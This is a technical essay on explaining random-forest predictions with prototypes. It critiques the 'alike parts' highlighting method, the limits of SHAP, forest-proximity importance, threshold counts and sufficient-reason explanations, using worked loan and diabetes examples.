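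LEAFAGE's chart can miss a feature that matters, because it defines importance as the size of a feature's weight times its value, which is zero whenever the value is zero. The man in example C had drunk nothing, so the amount he drank would get no importance unless the program had first shifted the scale, even though it is the only feature that matters. Nugent and Cunningham avoided this by ranking features by their coefficients alone, but that ranking depends on each column's units unless all the columns are on a common scale.

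Most of these importance scores also describe the model's behaviour around the instance being explained, not around the retrieved case. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 0.50 or an income below 30. Debt is decisive for $x$, whose income is 42, so the program could retrieve an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.56 and an income of 25. Paying off debt would get $x$ the loan, but the other applicant would still be refused because of their income. To detect this difference, a program has to compute importance for both rows, as it does when it looks for alike parts.

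## Alike parts: marking the features important to both rows

Karolczak and Stefanowski published a method for comparing the two rows in 2025 and extended it in May 2026. The method scores the importance of each column in the instance and in its nearest prototype, then highlights the columns that score highly in both. They call these columns the alike parts. The user still sees two complete rows, but the highlighting indicates where to look.

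### From two sets of scores to a few marks

The program first puts the two sets of scores on a common scale. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the score of column $l$ for row $x$, it squares each score and divides by the total:

$$\hat\phi_l(x)=\frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\phi_k(x)^2}$$

The results are shares that add up to 1. For each column, the program multiplies the instance's share by the prototype's, and it marks the columns whose product is above the average:

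$$w_l=\hat\phi_l(x)\,\hat\phi_l(p),\qquad \text{mark } l \text{ if } w_l>\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k$$

The product of the two shares is large only if both are fairly large, so a column that is important to only one row usually gets no mark.

The scores can come from any method that gives each column one number. For random forests, Karolczak and Stefanowski used Tree SHAP, the fast version of SHAP for trees, and Tree Interpreter, which follows a row down each tree and credits each tested column with the resulting change in class probability. In 2026 they added an option to mark a fixed number of columns, either $\sqrt d$ or $\log d$, rounded up. They also tried an algorithm for finding a natural cut-off in the list of products, but rejected it because its results depended too much on its settings.

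The example bank refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 0.50 or an income below 30. Applicant $x$ fails only the debt test, and the retrieved applicant fails both. If the reference is an accepted applicant, SHAP attributes the refusal of $x$ entirely to debt and splits the retrieved applicant's refusal equally between debt and income. After squaring, the shares of debt and income are 1 and 0 for $x$, and one half each for the retrieved applicant. Multiplying the two applicants' shares gives 0.5 for debt and 0 for every other column, so the program marks only debt, which is correct for $x$.

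The method also distinguishes loan models A and B by marking the debt ratio for A and income for B, so applicants can see which column to change.

### The apple example

Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the calculation with two apples from a data set in which seven measurements predict whether an apple is good or bad. The table shows the scores and products they printed, followed by the products their formula gives.

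| | Size | Weight | Sweetness | Crunchiness | Juiciness | Ripeness | Acidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance's score | −2.77 | −1.08 | −1.72 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 3.65 | 0.31 |
| Prototype's score | −0.97 | −0.20 | −3.07 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 3.16 | −0.52 |
| Printed product | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Recomputed product | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.000 |

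The recomputed products average 0.042. Ripeness is far above that average, sweetness is just above it, and size is below it, but the printed example marks all three. The printed products can't have come from the formula, because a product of two shares is never larger than either share, and ripeness has a printed product of 0.51 but only 49% of the instance's total. Marking the top $\lceil\sqrt7\rceil=3$ columns would give the printed marks, but the caption describes the rule based on the average.

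Small changes in the scores can also add or remove a mark. If sweetness had scored −1.50 for the instance instead of −1.72, its product would have fallen just below the average and it would have lost its mark. The user sees only the marks, so sweetness looks as important as ripeness, even though the product for ripeness is nearly five times as large.

The scores are puzzling because they are too large for a model that outputs probabilities. SHAP scores and the base value add up to the model's output, a property that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls local accuracy. Karolczak and Stefanowski trained their models in scikit-learn, where a forest outputs a class probability, so the scores for one row must add up to between −1 and 1. The prototype's seven scores add up to −2.12. Even a single score of 3.65 is impossible, because a SHAP score is an average of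 changes in the output, and a probability can't change by more than 1.

The numbers may be the apples' measurements. An online analysis of the data set, *apples*, gives a range of −7.2 to 6.4 for size and −5.9 to 7.2 for ripeness, evidently on a standardised scale. The printed scores would fit easily within those ranges. If the table shows measurements, the example marks columns with large values in both rows, regardless of importance. This would not affect the formulas, but it would confuse a reader who tries to learn the method from this example.

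### What "alike" means

A marked column has high importance in both rows, but its two values may be quite different, as with the diabetes patient from the first example. Marked values are in bold, and the last row is a prototype chosen with a modified selection method.

| | Pregnancies | Glucose | Blood pressure | Skin thickness | Insulin | BMI | Pedigree | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
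| Instance | 6 | 102 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 0.18 | 36 |
| Original prototype | 7 | **62** | 78 | 0 | 0 | 32.6 | 0.39 | 41 |
| New prototype | 7 | **125** | 86 | 0 | 0 | 37.6 | **0.30** | **51** |

With the original prototype, the program marks only glucose, which is 102 in one row and 62 in the other. Skin thickness and insulin match exactly but get no mark. The marking is useful because a user looking for similar values would have wrongly picked those two columns. But it doesn't show why glucose readings 40 points apart are a reason to treat two patients alike, and the word "alike" makes the display harder to understand.

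With the new prototype, the program also marks pedigree and age. The patient, the forest and the patient's importance scores are the same as before, so the choice of prototype doesn't affect whether age contributed to this prediction. Yet a user who sees the original prototype will probably conclude that only glucose mattered, while one who sees the new prototype will probably conclude that all three features did. The marks show which features mattered for both the patient and the prototype, but the user wanted to know which mattered for the patient. The patient's own importance scores show this without a prototype.

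Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that unmarked features show where the explanations of the two rows differ. But an unmarked feature may have mattered to only one of the rows or to neither, and users can't tell which from the display. Separate marks for the features important to the instance and those important to the prototype would solve this, and the program has already computed the necessary scores.

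Karolczak and Stefanowski consider the three marks an improvement because age and family history are known risk factors for diabetes. But a feature's link to the disease isn't evidence that the forest relies on it, and this kind of check can be misleading. In *Explainable AI*, Karolczak (2025) told an audience about a colleague who looked at a model's importance scores and said that they made no sense and that the team needed a better model. A week later, Karolczak showed scores for the same model from a different method, and the colleague was happy to go ahead with it. The colleague was judging the model by how plausible the scores looked, although only the scoring method had changed.

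One could instead test the marks by checking whether changing the values in marked columns affects the forest's output more than changing the values in the others. Karolczak and Stefanowski don't report such a test, but they explain that they display the unmarked columns because deleting them from a prototype can send it to different leaves and even change its class. The forest's decision can therefore depend on unmarked columns.

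### Opposite directions and unimportant features

Squaring the scores removes their signs, so the program can mark a column that pushed the two predictions in opposite directions. This may have happened in Karolczak and Stefanowski's other diabetes example. The patient and the original prototype are both in the diabetes class, and the program marks glucose, although the patient's reading is 100 and the prototype's is 171. High glucose is a sign of diabetes, so the reading of 171 probably pushed the forest towards that class. The reading of 100 probably pushed it away, since the patient with a reading of 102 was in the class without diabetes.

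The problem is easy to check in loan model C, which rejects applicants when 10 × debt ratio − 0.5 × years in the job is above 2. Suppose the average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.35 and 10 years in the job. In a weighted sum like this one, a column's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| | Debt ratio | Years in job | Score of debt | Score of years | Share of debt | Share of years |
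|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Prototype | 0.95 | 14 | +6 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Model C gives both applicants a score of 2.5 and refuses them, but for opposite reasons. The instance has little debt but has just started work, while the prototype has a long employment history and heavy debt. The products are 0.035 for debt and 0.096 for years in the job. Both are above the four-column average of 0.033, so the program marks both features, and a user would naturally assume that the two applicants failed for the same reasons. A good distance measure would rarely pair these two if a better prototype were available, but a small set may not contain one.

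The 2026 version lets the user keep the signs by skipping the squaring, but the marking rule doesn't work well with negative numbers. The products become −6 for debt, −10 for years in the job, and 0 for income and age. Their average is −4, so the rule marks the two columns above it, income and age, which model C doesn't use. A rule that marked only columns with a positive product would leave all four unmarked, correctly showing that the two refusals have no reason in common.

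The rule can also mark columns when the two rows depend on almost entirely different ones. Suppose debt has 98% of the instance's importance and income 2%, and the prototype has the reverse. Both products are about 0.02, but the other two columns have products of zero, so debt and income are both above the average and get marked. The marks alone don't show how little the rows share, but the program could display the sum of the products as a warning. The sum is only about 0.04 here, and would be 1 if both rows depended on the same single column.

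Karolczak and Stefanowski also tried two alternatives to the product:

$$w_l=1-\bigl|\hat\phi_l(x)-\hat\phi_l(p)\bigr|\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_l=1-\bigl(\hat\phi_l(x)-\hat\phi_l(p)\bigr)^2$$

These formulas measure whether a column is equally important to both rows, so a column that is equally unimportant to both gets the full weight of 1. For $x$ and $p$ under model A, the debt ratio has a share of 1 in both rows and the other columns have shares of 0. All four columns therefore get a weight of 1, none is above the average, and the program marks nothing. With the apple scores, both alternatives give acidity the highest weight, although its share is about 1% or less in each row. They also mark the weight, crunchiness, juiciness and ripeness columns, but not size or sweetness. The product is the better choice for finding features that matter to both rows.

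### What the new selection method rewards

The new prototype in the diabetes table comes from a change to the way the program selects prototypes. The original methods look for prototypes that are close to the training rows. Karolczak and Stefanowski add a term for shared importance, $s(x,p)=\sum_l w_l$, with a weight $\beta$ that the user sets:

$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P}\bigl[d(x_i,p)+\beta\,s(x_i,p)\bigr]$$

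The program minimises this total, so shared importance counts as a cost. Suppose a training row can have either of two prototypes:

| | Distance | Shared importance | Cost if β = 0 | Cost if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Second prototype | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The first prototype ranks higher without the new term, but setting $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the second one ahead, although it is farther away and has less shared importance. This is a strange result for a method meant to show users what two rows have in common.

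The two papers give different accounts of what $\beta$ does. In 2025, Karolczak and Stefanowski wrote that the new term encourages prototypes with varied important features. But they also reported that similarity in importance tended to rise with $\beta$, and took this to mean that a high $\beta$ favours prototypes that match the instance's important features. The formula should have the opposite effect, because it penalises a prototype for sharing important features with the training rows it represents. In 2026, they described $\beta$ both as a trade-off between distance and alignment in importance and as a penalty on repeated use of the same features. The second description is closer to the formula but not quite right, because the formula never compares one prototype with another.

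The term also depends on how many features share the importance. If two rows depend only on glucose, their shared importance is 1. If both depend equally on glucose, pedigree and age, it is one third, even though the rows agree just as completely. The penalty therefore favours pairs whose importance is spread over several columns, and the program marks more columns for such pairs. This could be why the new prototype for the diabetes patient has three marks instead of one. Under model A, the debt ratio has all the importance for every refused applicant, so the term adds the same amount to every match between refused applicants and can't influence which of them becomes a prototype.

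As evidence for variety, Karolczak and Stefanowski count how often each feature is marked. On the apple data, these counts were more even across the seven features with $\beta$ at 2.5 than at 0.5. More even counts may help a user who looks through all the prototypes to learn about the forest as a whole, but they are a doubtful aim for explaining a single decision. If a forest relies on ripeness for most apples, an accurate program will usually mark that feature.

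To favour prototypes with the same important features, a program could use $1-s(x,p)$ in place of $s(x,p)$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the costs in the example would then be 0.65 for the first prototype and 0.80 for the second, so the program would choose the first, which is closer and has more shared importance. This version would still favour pairs that depend on a single feature, because only they can reach a shared importance of 1.

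### Fidelity on six data sets

Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the new objective by measuring the prototypes' fidelity to the forest. They applied it to A-PETE, SM-A and G-KM, which selects an equal number of prototypes in each class. The table shows the fidelity of each original method, then of its new version with Tree SHAP.

| Data set | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 0.787 → 0.864 | 0.932 → 0.949 | 0.787 → 0.611 |
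| Australia Rain | 0.930 → 0.892 | 0.956 → 0.935 | 0.893 → 0.887 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.000 → 0.965 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.851 |
| Diabetes | 0.903 → 0.864 | 0.909 → 0.955 | 0.883 → 0.948 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 0.962 → 0.962 | 0.952 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.856 |
| Wine Quality | 0.760 → 0.786 | 0.798 → 0.867 | 0.769 → 0.786 |

With Tree SHAP, fidelity rose in seven of the 18 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in three. The largest gain was about 8 percentage points and the largest loss about 18, with an average loss of 1.3 points. With Tree Interpreter, fidelity rose in eight comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in three. Karolczak and Stefanowski conclude that the new term doesn't necessarily reduce fidelity. That is fair, especially for G-KM. With Tree SHAP, its fidelity fell on only one of the six data sets, while SM-A's fell on four.

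They also report a positive trend towards better fidelity, with a $p$ of about 0.068. Comparing the best score from any method on each data set, with and without the new term, reproduces this figure. The new term is ahead on four data sets and ties on two. But the new version had six chances at the best score, from three methods with two kinds of importance score, while the original had three. The 0.068 also comes from an approximation that is poor for so few data sets. The exact calculation with four gains and two ties gives 0.125.

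The tuning favours the new version as well. Karolczak and Stefanowski say that their automatic search chose the settings that maximised fidelity on the test set. Choosing settings this way makes every result look better than it would on new data, but it helps the new version more because there are more settings to try, including $\beta$ and the choice between the product and its alternatives. This makes the large losses surprising. With $\beta$ close to zero, the new objective is almost the same as the old one, so a thorough search that allowed such values should have found a result close to the original. Either the search excluded those values or it missed good settings.

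In 2025, Karolczak and Stefanowski measured accuracy on the true classes, and the new version scored higher in all 18 comparisons. On the breast cancer data, for instance, the original SM-A scored 0.344 and the new version 0.623. In 2026, after tuning, the original SM-A's predictions matched the forest's on every test row in that data set, and the new version did worse. The two papers use different measures, but the change suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from poor settings for the original methods.

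The prototypes with the new importance term beat the best of three simple imitations of the forest on all six data sets, a significant result. The original prototypes also beat all three on every data set, so the advantage can't be attributed to that term.

None of these experiments tests the marks, because the surrogate labels the test rows without using them. A program that marked columns at random would have the same fidelity. The 2025 abstract nevertheless states that the experiments demonstrate better "user comprehension", although no users took part and the paper's discussion leaves that question to future research. The 2026 paper instead describes better comprehension as a central hypothesis that still needs direct tests with people.

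### Weaknesses of SHAP that the marks inherit

If the importance scores are wrong, the marks will be wrong too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) summarises the theorem used to justify SHAP. Let $v$ be the function that gives the expected output when only some columns are known. With a suitable choice of $v$, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy and two other reasonable conditions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen $v$ is the right one, and the survey also lists known problems, including sensitivity to correlated features.

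*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that SHAP sometimes divides importance between two correlated features, and sometimes gives one a positive score and the other a negative one. The paper still uses SHAP, but adds a correlation check and removes some of the duplicates.

Squaring makes this problem worse for alike parts. Suppose income scores 0.6 and debt 0.5 for both rows, and two other columns score zero. The program marks income and debt. Now suppose the table records income in two nearly identical columns, and each scores 0.3. Squaring reduces each of these scores to 0.09, compared with 0.25 for debt, so the program marks only debt, even though the two income columns together outscored debt before squaring.

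Even without duplicates, the way a column is represented can change its importance. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed this for common choices, such as sorting ages into bins, and showed that somebody could exploit it to hide discrimination.

The choice of reference changed the scores of glucose and BMI in the toy medical model, and it can even reverse a score's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $g(x)=x_1-x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2=4$. If other people's values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the SHAP score of $x_2$ is $13-16=-3$. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is $+12$. Yet the model and the person are the same in both cases, and increasing $x_2$ from 4 always lowers the output. Restoring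 the signs to alike parts would therefore show users whether a value helped or hurt compared with the average person, but they still wouldn't know which way to change it.

Some versions of SHAP also give different scores each time they run, because they fill in the unknown columns from a random sample of rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times with different samples of 100 rows. For one neural network trained on credit data, two runs ranked different features first 43% of the time. Tree SHAP doesn't need this sampling, so alike parts for a forest can avoid the problem. But on small data sets, including one on diabetes, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. A retrained forest is a different model, so its explanations may legitimately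 differ, but patients may be surprised to get new reasons for the same prediction.

In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), on average 47% of the inputs that SHAP counted as relevant had no effective connection to the network's hidden layer, so the model didn't use them. Interventional SHAP should give such inputs a score of zero (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). The errors therefore probably came from approximation or from the way the program filled in unknown inputs.

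That guarantee covers only features that the model never uses. A more basic objection concerns features that the model uses for some rows but not for the row in question. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes/no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
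| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the row $(1,1)$, only feature 1 seems to matter. As long as it is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. If all four rows are equally likely, the expected outputs are

$$v(\varnothing)=0.75,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=1.25,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

and the SHAP scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

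Feature 1 gets no importance, and feature 2 gets all of it.

Alike parts would pass this error on to the user. Suppose the program explains $(1,1)$ with the prototype $(1,0)$, which has the same output. The prototype's scores are 0.5 and −0.25, so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The instance's shares are 0 and 1. Multiplying the two rows' shares gives 0 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2. The program therefore marks feature 2, although the two rows have different values for it and changing it affects neither output while feature 1 stays at 1.

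Defenders of SHAP can reply that feature 2 does affect the output when feature 1 is 0. SHAP averages over such cases by design, so its score measures something different from what Létoffé and colleagues ask about. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a user looking at a marked column wants to know about this decision, not an average over rows with other values.

Critics also construct these examples deliberately. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) describes choosing a tree's outputs so that the influential features score exactly zero. Real forests will seldom produce such an exact reversal, though smaller distortions of the same kind could be common. The example doesn't depend on using outputs of 1.5 and −0.5. Adding one half to every output and halving the result gives valid probabilities of 0.75, 1 and 0, and feature 1 still scores zero. However, if the predicted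 class is "yes" whenever the probability is above one half, the class depends on both features, so marking feature 2 is easier to defend.

Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who also defend SHAP because it has contributed to important discoveries and its original paper has more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour. The case against SHAP has not persuaded everyone. NeurIPS, the conference where SHAP first appeared, did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), though anyone can check the arithmetic in the four-row example.

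Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but redefine $v$ so that $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing feature 2 does not, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. A feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Alike parts work with any importance score, so the program could use these scores instead and would then mark feature 1 for the rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

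The choice of score would often change the marks. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under the two definitions on ten tabular data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was below one half on seven of them, though this doesn't show which definition helps users more. The new scores are also harder to compute. For complex models, no fast method can check whether a set of columns guarantees the prediction for every possible row. Létoffé and colleagues' program can check a sample of rows instead, but a guarantee that holds throughout the sample may fail for an applicant outside it.

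## Explaining the match itself: which features put two rows in the same leaves

Even accurate importance scores for both rows don't explain why the model treats the rows as similar. Alike parts are found by explaining the refusals of $x$ and $p$ separately, then comparing the two explanations. An applicant who is shown $p$ may also want to know what makes it a close match. A random forest allows an exact answer, because two rows are close when many trees send them to the same leaf, and each tree does so by testing particular features.

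In the four-tree loan forest, $x$ has an income of 42 and a debt ratio of 0.55. The refused prototype $p$ has 58 and 0.90, and the accepted applicant $q$ has 43 and 0.44.

| | Features tested for $x$ | $x$ and $p$ | $x$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | debt | same leaf | separated by debt |
| Tree 2 | debt, then income | same leaf | separated by debt |
| Tree 3 | debt | same leaf | separated by debt |
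| Tree 4 | income | separated by income | same leaf |

Rows $x$ and $p$ fall in the same leaf in three trees. All three trees test debt, and one also tests income. The two rows therefore match mainly on debt, and only income keeps them from matching in every tree. The reverse is true of $x$ and $q$, which match mainly on income and are separated only by debt.

Explaining the two predictions separately doesn't show why the rows match. With the share of votes to refuse as the output and an accepted applicant with an income of 70 and a debt ratio of 0.30 as the reference, SHAP gives debt 0.625 and income 0.375 for $x$, and debt 0.625 and income 0.125 for $p$. These scores correctly show that income counted towards both refusals, but not that it is the only feature that separates the two applicants. The scores for $x$ also stay the same if the bank shows $q$ instead of $p$, although $x$ and $q$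 match for a different reason.

*Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) uses both forest proximities and SHAP scores but doesn't connect them. It writes a forest's prediction of a corporate bond's return as a weighted sum over past trades, with the proximities as weights. On average, coming close to the forest's output took about 500 of the 7,500 training trades. The paper then plots the most heavily weighted trades on the features with the highest SHAP scores for that bond. Those scores explain the bond's prediction, but not what put the other trades in the same leaves.

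For a pair of rows, one can divide the tree-space distance among the features. Let $D_j(x,z)$ be the share of trees in which the first test that separates $x$ and $z$ uses feature $j$. Every tree that separates the rows has exactly one such test, so

$$\sum_j D_j(x,z)=d(x,z)$$

For $x$ and $p$, the whole distance of 0.25 comes from income. For $x$ and $q$, the whole 0.75 comes from debt.

The division of credit depends partly on the order of the tests. The accepted 60-year-old from the earlier example has an income of 90 and a debt ratio of 0.47. Tree 2 tests debt first, so debt gets the credit for separating this applicant from $x$, although income would have separated them too.

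The features that produce a match are harder to rank than those that separate two rows, because every test on a shared path contributes to the match. A path with seven tests can involve most of the columns in an eight-column table. Listing the tested features would then help the user very little, so a program also has to measure how easily changing each feature would break the match.

### Proximity importance

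The software package in *RFX-Fuse*, from March 2026, has a measure of this kind called proximity importance. It replaces one feature's value with the value from a randomly chosen row, the donor, and checks whether the changed row ends in a different leaf. If $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the set of trees that did not train on $x$ and that classify it correctly, and $\tilde x^{(k)}$ is $x$ with feature $k$ replaced, the importance is

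$$\Pi_k(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_x}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\ell_t(x)\neq\ell_t(\tilde x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

A feature's importance for the match differs from its importance for the prediction because a row can change leaves without changing the tree's vote, as tree 2 showed. In the paper's credit data, the number of credit cards had a fairly strong effect on how the forest grouped borrowers, although it predicted default only weakly.

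*RFX-Fuse* presents proximity importance as an explanation of why a row is similar to its neighbours, but the only other row in the formula is the donor, which need not be a neighbour. The formula describes how one row's place in the forest depends on its features, regardless of which row the user sees beside it.

In the loan forest, suppose $x$ is a past borrower who defaulted, none of the four trees was trained on $x$, and the donor has an income of 70 and a debt ratio of 0.30. The second column of the table gives the proximity importance. The last two columns consider only the leaves that $x$ shares with the other applicant, and give the number of those matches each replacement would break.

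| | Proximity importance for $x$ | Matches with $p$ broken | Matches with $q$ broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Income | 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Years in job | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Age | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Proximity importance ranks debt first whether the bank shows $p$ or $q$, although $x$ and $q$ do not match on debt in any tree. Counting broken matches gives the right answer for both pairs. The program already computes the leaves, so this would be a small change.

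Proximity importance uses only the trees that classify the row correctly, which causes another problem. If the forest wrongly refused an applicant who would have repaid, the correct trees are the ones that voted to accept, so proximity importance would describe the applicant's place in the trees that voted against the decision. A new applicant has no known outcome, so the formula needs a different rule, such as using all the trees or only those that agree with the forest.

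In the paper's main credit example, the forest gives a borrower a 98.4% chance of default, and nine of the ten most similar borrowers did default. Outstanding debt and the interest rate have the highest proximity importance, at 0.0068 and 0.0056. Under the printed formula, 0.0068 would mean that replacing the debt changed the leaf in fewer than 1% of trees, which is implausibly low for the top feature. The paper also describes a calculation in which each change of leaf adds one divided by the number of rows that the tree classified correctly. With 500 trees and 46,396 training rows, a feature that changed the leaf in every tree would score only about 0.014, so 0.0068 would correspond to about half the trees. The difference in scale hardly affects the ranking of features for a borrower, but readers can't take the scores as shares of trees.

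The paper then drafts a notice for this borrower, which gives the debt and the interest rate as the reasons for denial. But a third feature, the age of the credit history, ranks highest in the paper's ordinary importance scores for the prediction. The notice explains the denial with features that were important for similarity. *RFX-Fuse* reports no experiment on whether people understand the difference between the two kinds of score.

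An earlier method, from Whitmore, George and Hudson (2018), *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances*, did compare the changed row with other rows. It flipped one yes/no feature at a time and measured whether the row moved towards its own class or away from it in tree space. They tested this on 428 chemicals with two forests, one predicting a high octane number and the other a high cetane number. Fuels with a high octane number tend to have a low cetane number, so a molecular feature that counts towards one should count against the other. The signs were opposite for 69% of the 126,360 contributions, compared with about 54% expected by chance. The method explains a row's position relative to whole classes, so it too would give the same answer for $p$ as for any other prototype.

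### Counting the thresholds between two rows

In *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest*, Harvey, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a score that does depend on both rows. Their program finds a real case that the forest puts in the other class, preferably one close to the instance by RF-GAP, the refined forest proximity. It then draws a straight line from the instance to that case and counts how many of the forest's thresholds the line crosses for each feature. The sign of the count shows whether the feature's value has to rise (plus) or fall (minus) to reach the other case. The count comes from an earlier paper on detecting unusual rows, *Explainable Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Random Forest* (Harvey, Rosaler and colleagues, 2025).

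On the line from $x$ to $q$, the debt ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.44 and crosses the thresholds in trees 1, 2 and 3, so its score is −3. Income rises from 42 to 43 and crosses none, so its score is 0. Both features were candidates when we had only the two rows, but counting the crossings leaves only debt.

The count is less exact for the accepted 60-year-old, who differs from $x$ in all four columns. The count correctly gives zero to age and years in the job, and it gives income +2 and debt −2. But in tree 2, the line first crosses the income threshold of 60, which changes the vote to accept. It then crosses the debt threshold of 0.50 into another leaf that also votes to accept. The second crossing counts as much as the first, although it doesn't change the vote.

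A straight line between two distant rows can also pass through regions with no data, where a forest may have few thresholds to count. Harvey and colleagues therefore offer a version that moves in steps, each comparing two real people. From each row, the program goes to the closest row with a better predicted outcome and adds up the threshold crossings along the way.

They tried the method on the German Credit data set, which describes 1,000 people. Giving each possible answer to a categorical question its own yes/no column produced 61 columns. One applicant had a 49% predicted chance of being a good risk, and the nearest applicant classified as good had 58%. Only 12 of the 61 columns had a nonzero count. A list of 12 columns is short enough to read, but it is short partly because any column in which both people have the same value must have a count of zero.

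Age had the second-highest count for this applicant, who was 34, while the other person was 42. Changing only the applicant's age to 42 raised the chance to 52% and reversed the classification. The SHAP score for age was positive because being 34 helped this applicant compared with the average over the data, but being 42 would have helped more. A reader could easily take the positive score to mean that age was not the problem. The count is the better guide to what separates these two people, although an applicant can't change their age.

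In a larger test, Harvey and colleagues found the nearest case of the other class for each of 500 people. They ranked the features by threshold count or by the person's SHAP scores, copied the other case's values for the top few features, and checked whether the class changed. Choosing cases by forest distance and features by threshold count changed the class most often, however many features they copied.

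This is good evidence that the count finds features that matter to the difference between two rows. But the comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because its scores used only the original person. SHAP may rank a feature first even if both people have the same value for it, and copying that value changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use the other person as SHAP's reference. For $x$ with $q$ as the reference, SHAP gives debt 0.75 and income 0, which agrees with the threshold count.

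The threshold count explains how $x$ and $p$ differ, so it can't explain why they match. The line between them crosses one income threshold and no others, so debt and age both score zero. Debt scores zero because both applicants are on the same side of every debt threshold, and age does because the forest has no age thresholds. When two rows fall in the same leaf of a tree, none of that tree's thresholds lie between them, so the trees that make a prototype close add nothing to the count.

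### The features that fix the nearest prototype's class

One can also ask which of the instance's values are enough to secure its class. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, start from the complaint that prototypes raise: when rows have hundreds of features, showing the neighbours doesn't reveal which features are important. They look instead for a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the classification, as in Létoffé and colleagues' scores. If $f$ is the classifier, a set $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ when

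$$f(y)=f(x)\quad\text{for every row } y \text{ with } y_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S$$

To restate their three-feature example as a loan rule, suppose a bank lends to people who have a job and also have either savings or a guarantor. The training set contains all eight combinations, so every row is its own nearest neighbour. The bank refuses an applicant who has none of the three. Having no job is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is having neither savings nor a guarantor. Both reasons are minimal, because dropping a feature from either would make it insufficient, but only the first is a minimum sufficient reason, meaning the smallest possible.

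The smallest sufficient reason for a refusal can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Someone told only that they lack a job might find one and be refused again for having neither savings nor a guarantor. To get the loan, the applicant has to remove every sufficient reason for refusal.

A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the class. The result depends on the order. Dropping the job first leaves savings and guarantor, while dropping savings first leaves only the job.

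The guarantee is hard to check because there may be an enormous number of possible rows. With yes/no features and a single nearest neighbour, Barceló and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one test row for each training row of the other class. The test row keeps the instance's values in the fixed columns and copies the training row's values in the rest. If none of these test rows changes class, no other row can, because each copied value brings the test row one step closer to that training row and at most one step closer to any other.

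For a nearest-prototype explanation, this procedure uses the prototypes as its training rows. With 20 columns and ten prototypes of the other class, finding a minimal reason takes at most 200 test rows. The search takes longer if the classifier uses a vote among several neighbours, or if the user insists on the smallest reason. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, and "hard" means no known method is fast on every data set.

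| | One neighbour | Vote of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reason, Euclidean distance | fast | fast |
| Minimal reason, sum of absolute differences | fast | hard |
| Minimal reason, number of differing yes/no columns | fast | hard |
| Smallest reason, any of these distances | hard | hard |

These results matter less for small tables. Eight columns give only 256 sets of columns, so a computer can find the smallest reason by checking them all. In experiments on a laptop, Barceló and colleagues computed minimal reasons for images of handwritten digits, with hundreds of features per image and up to about a thousand training images.

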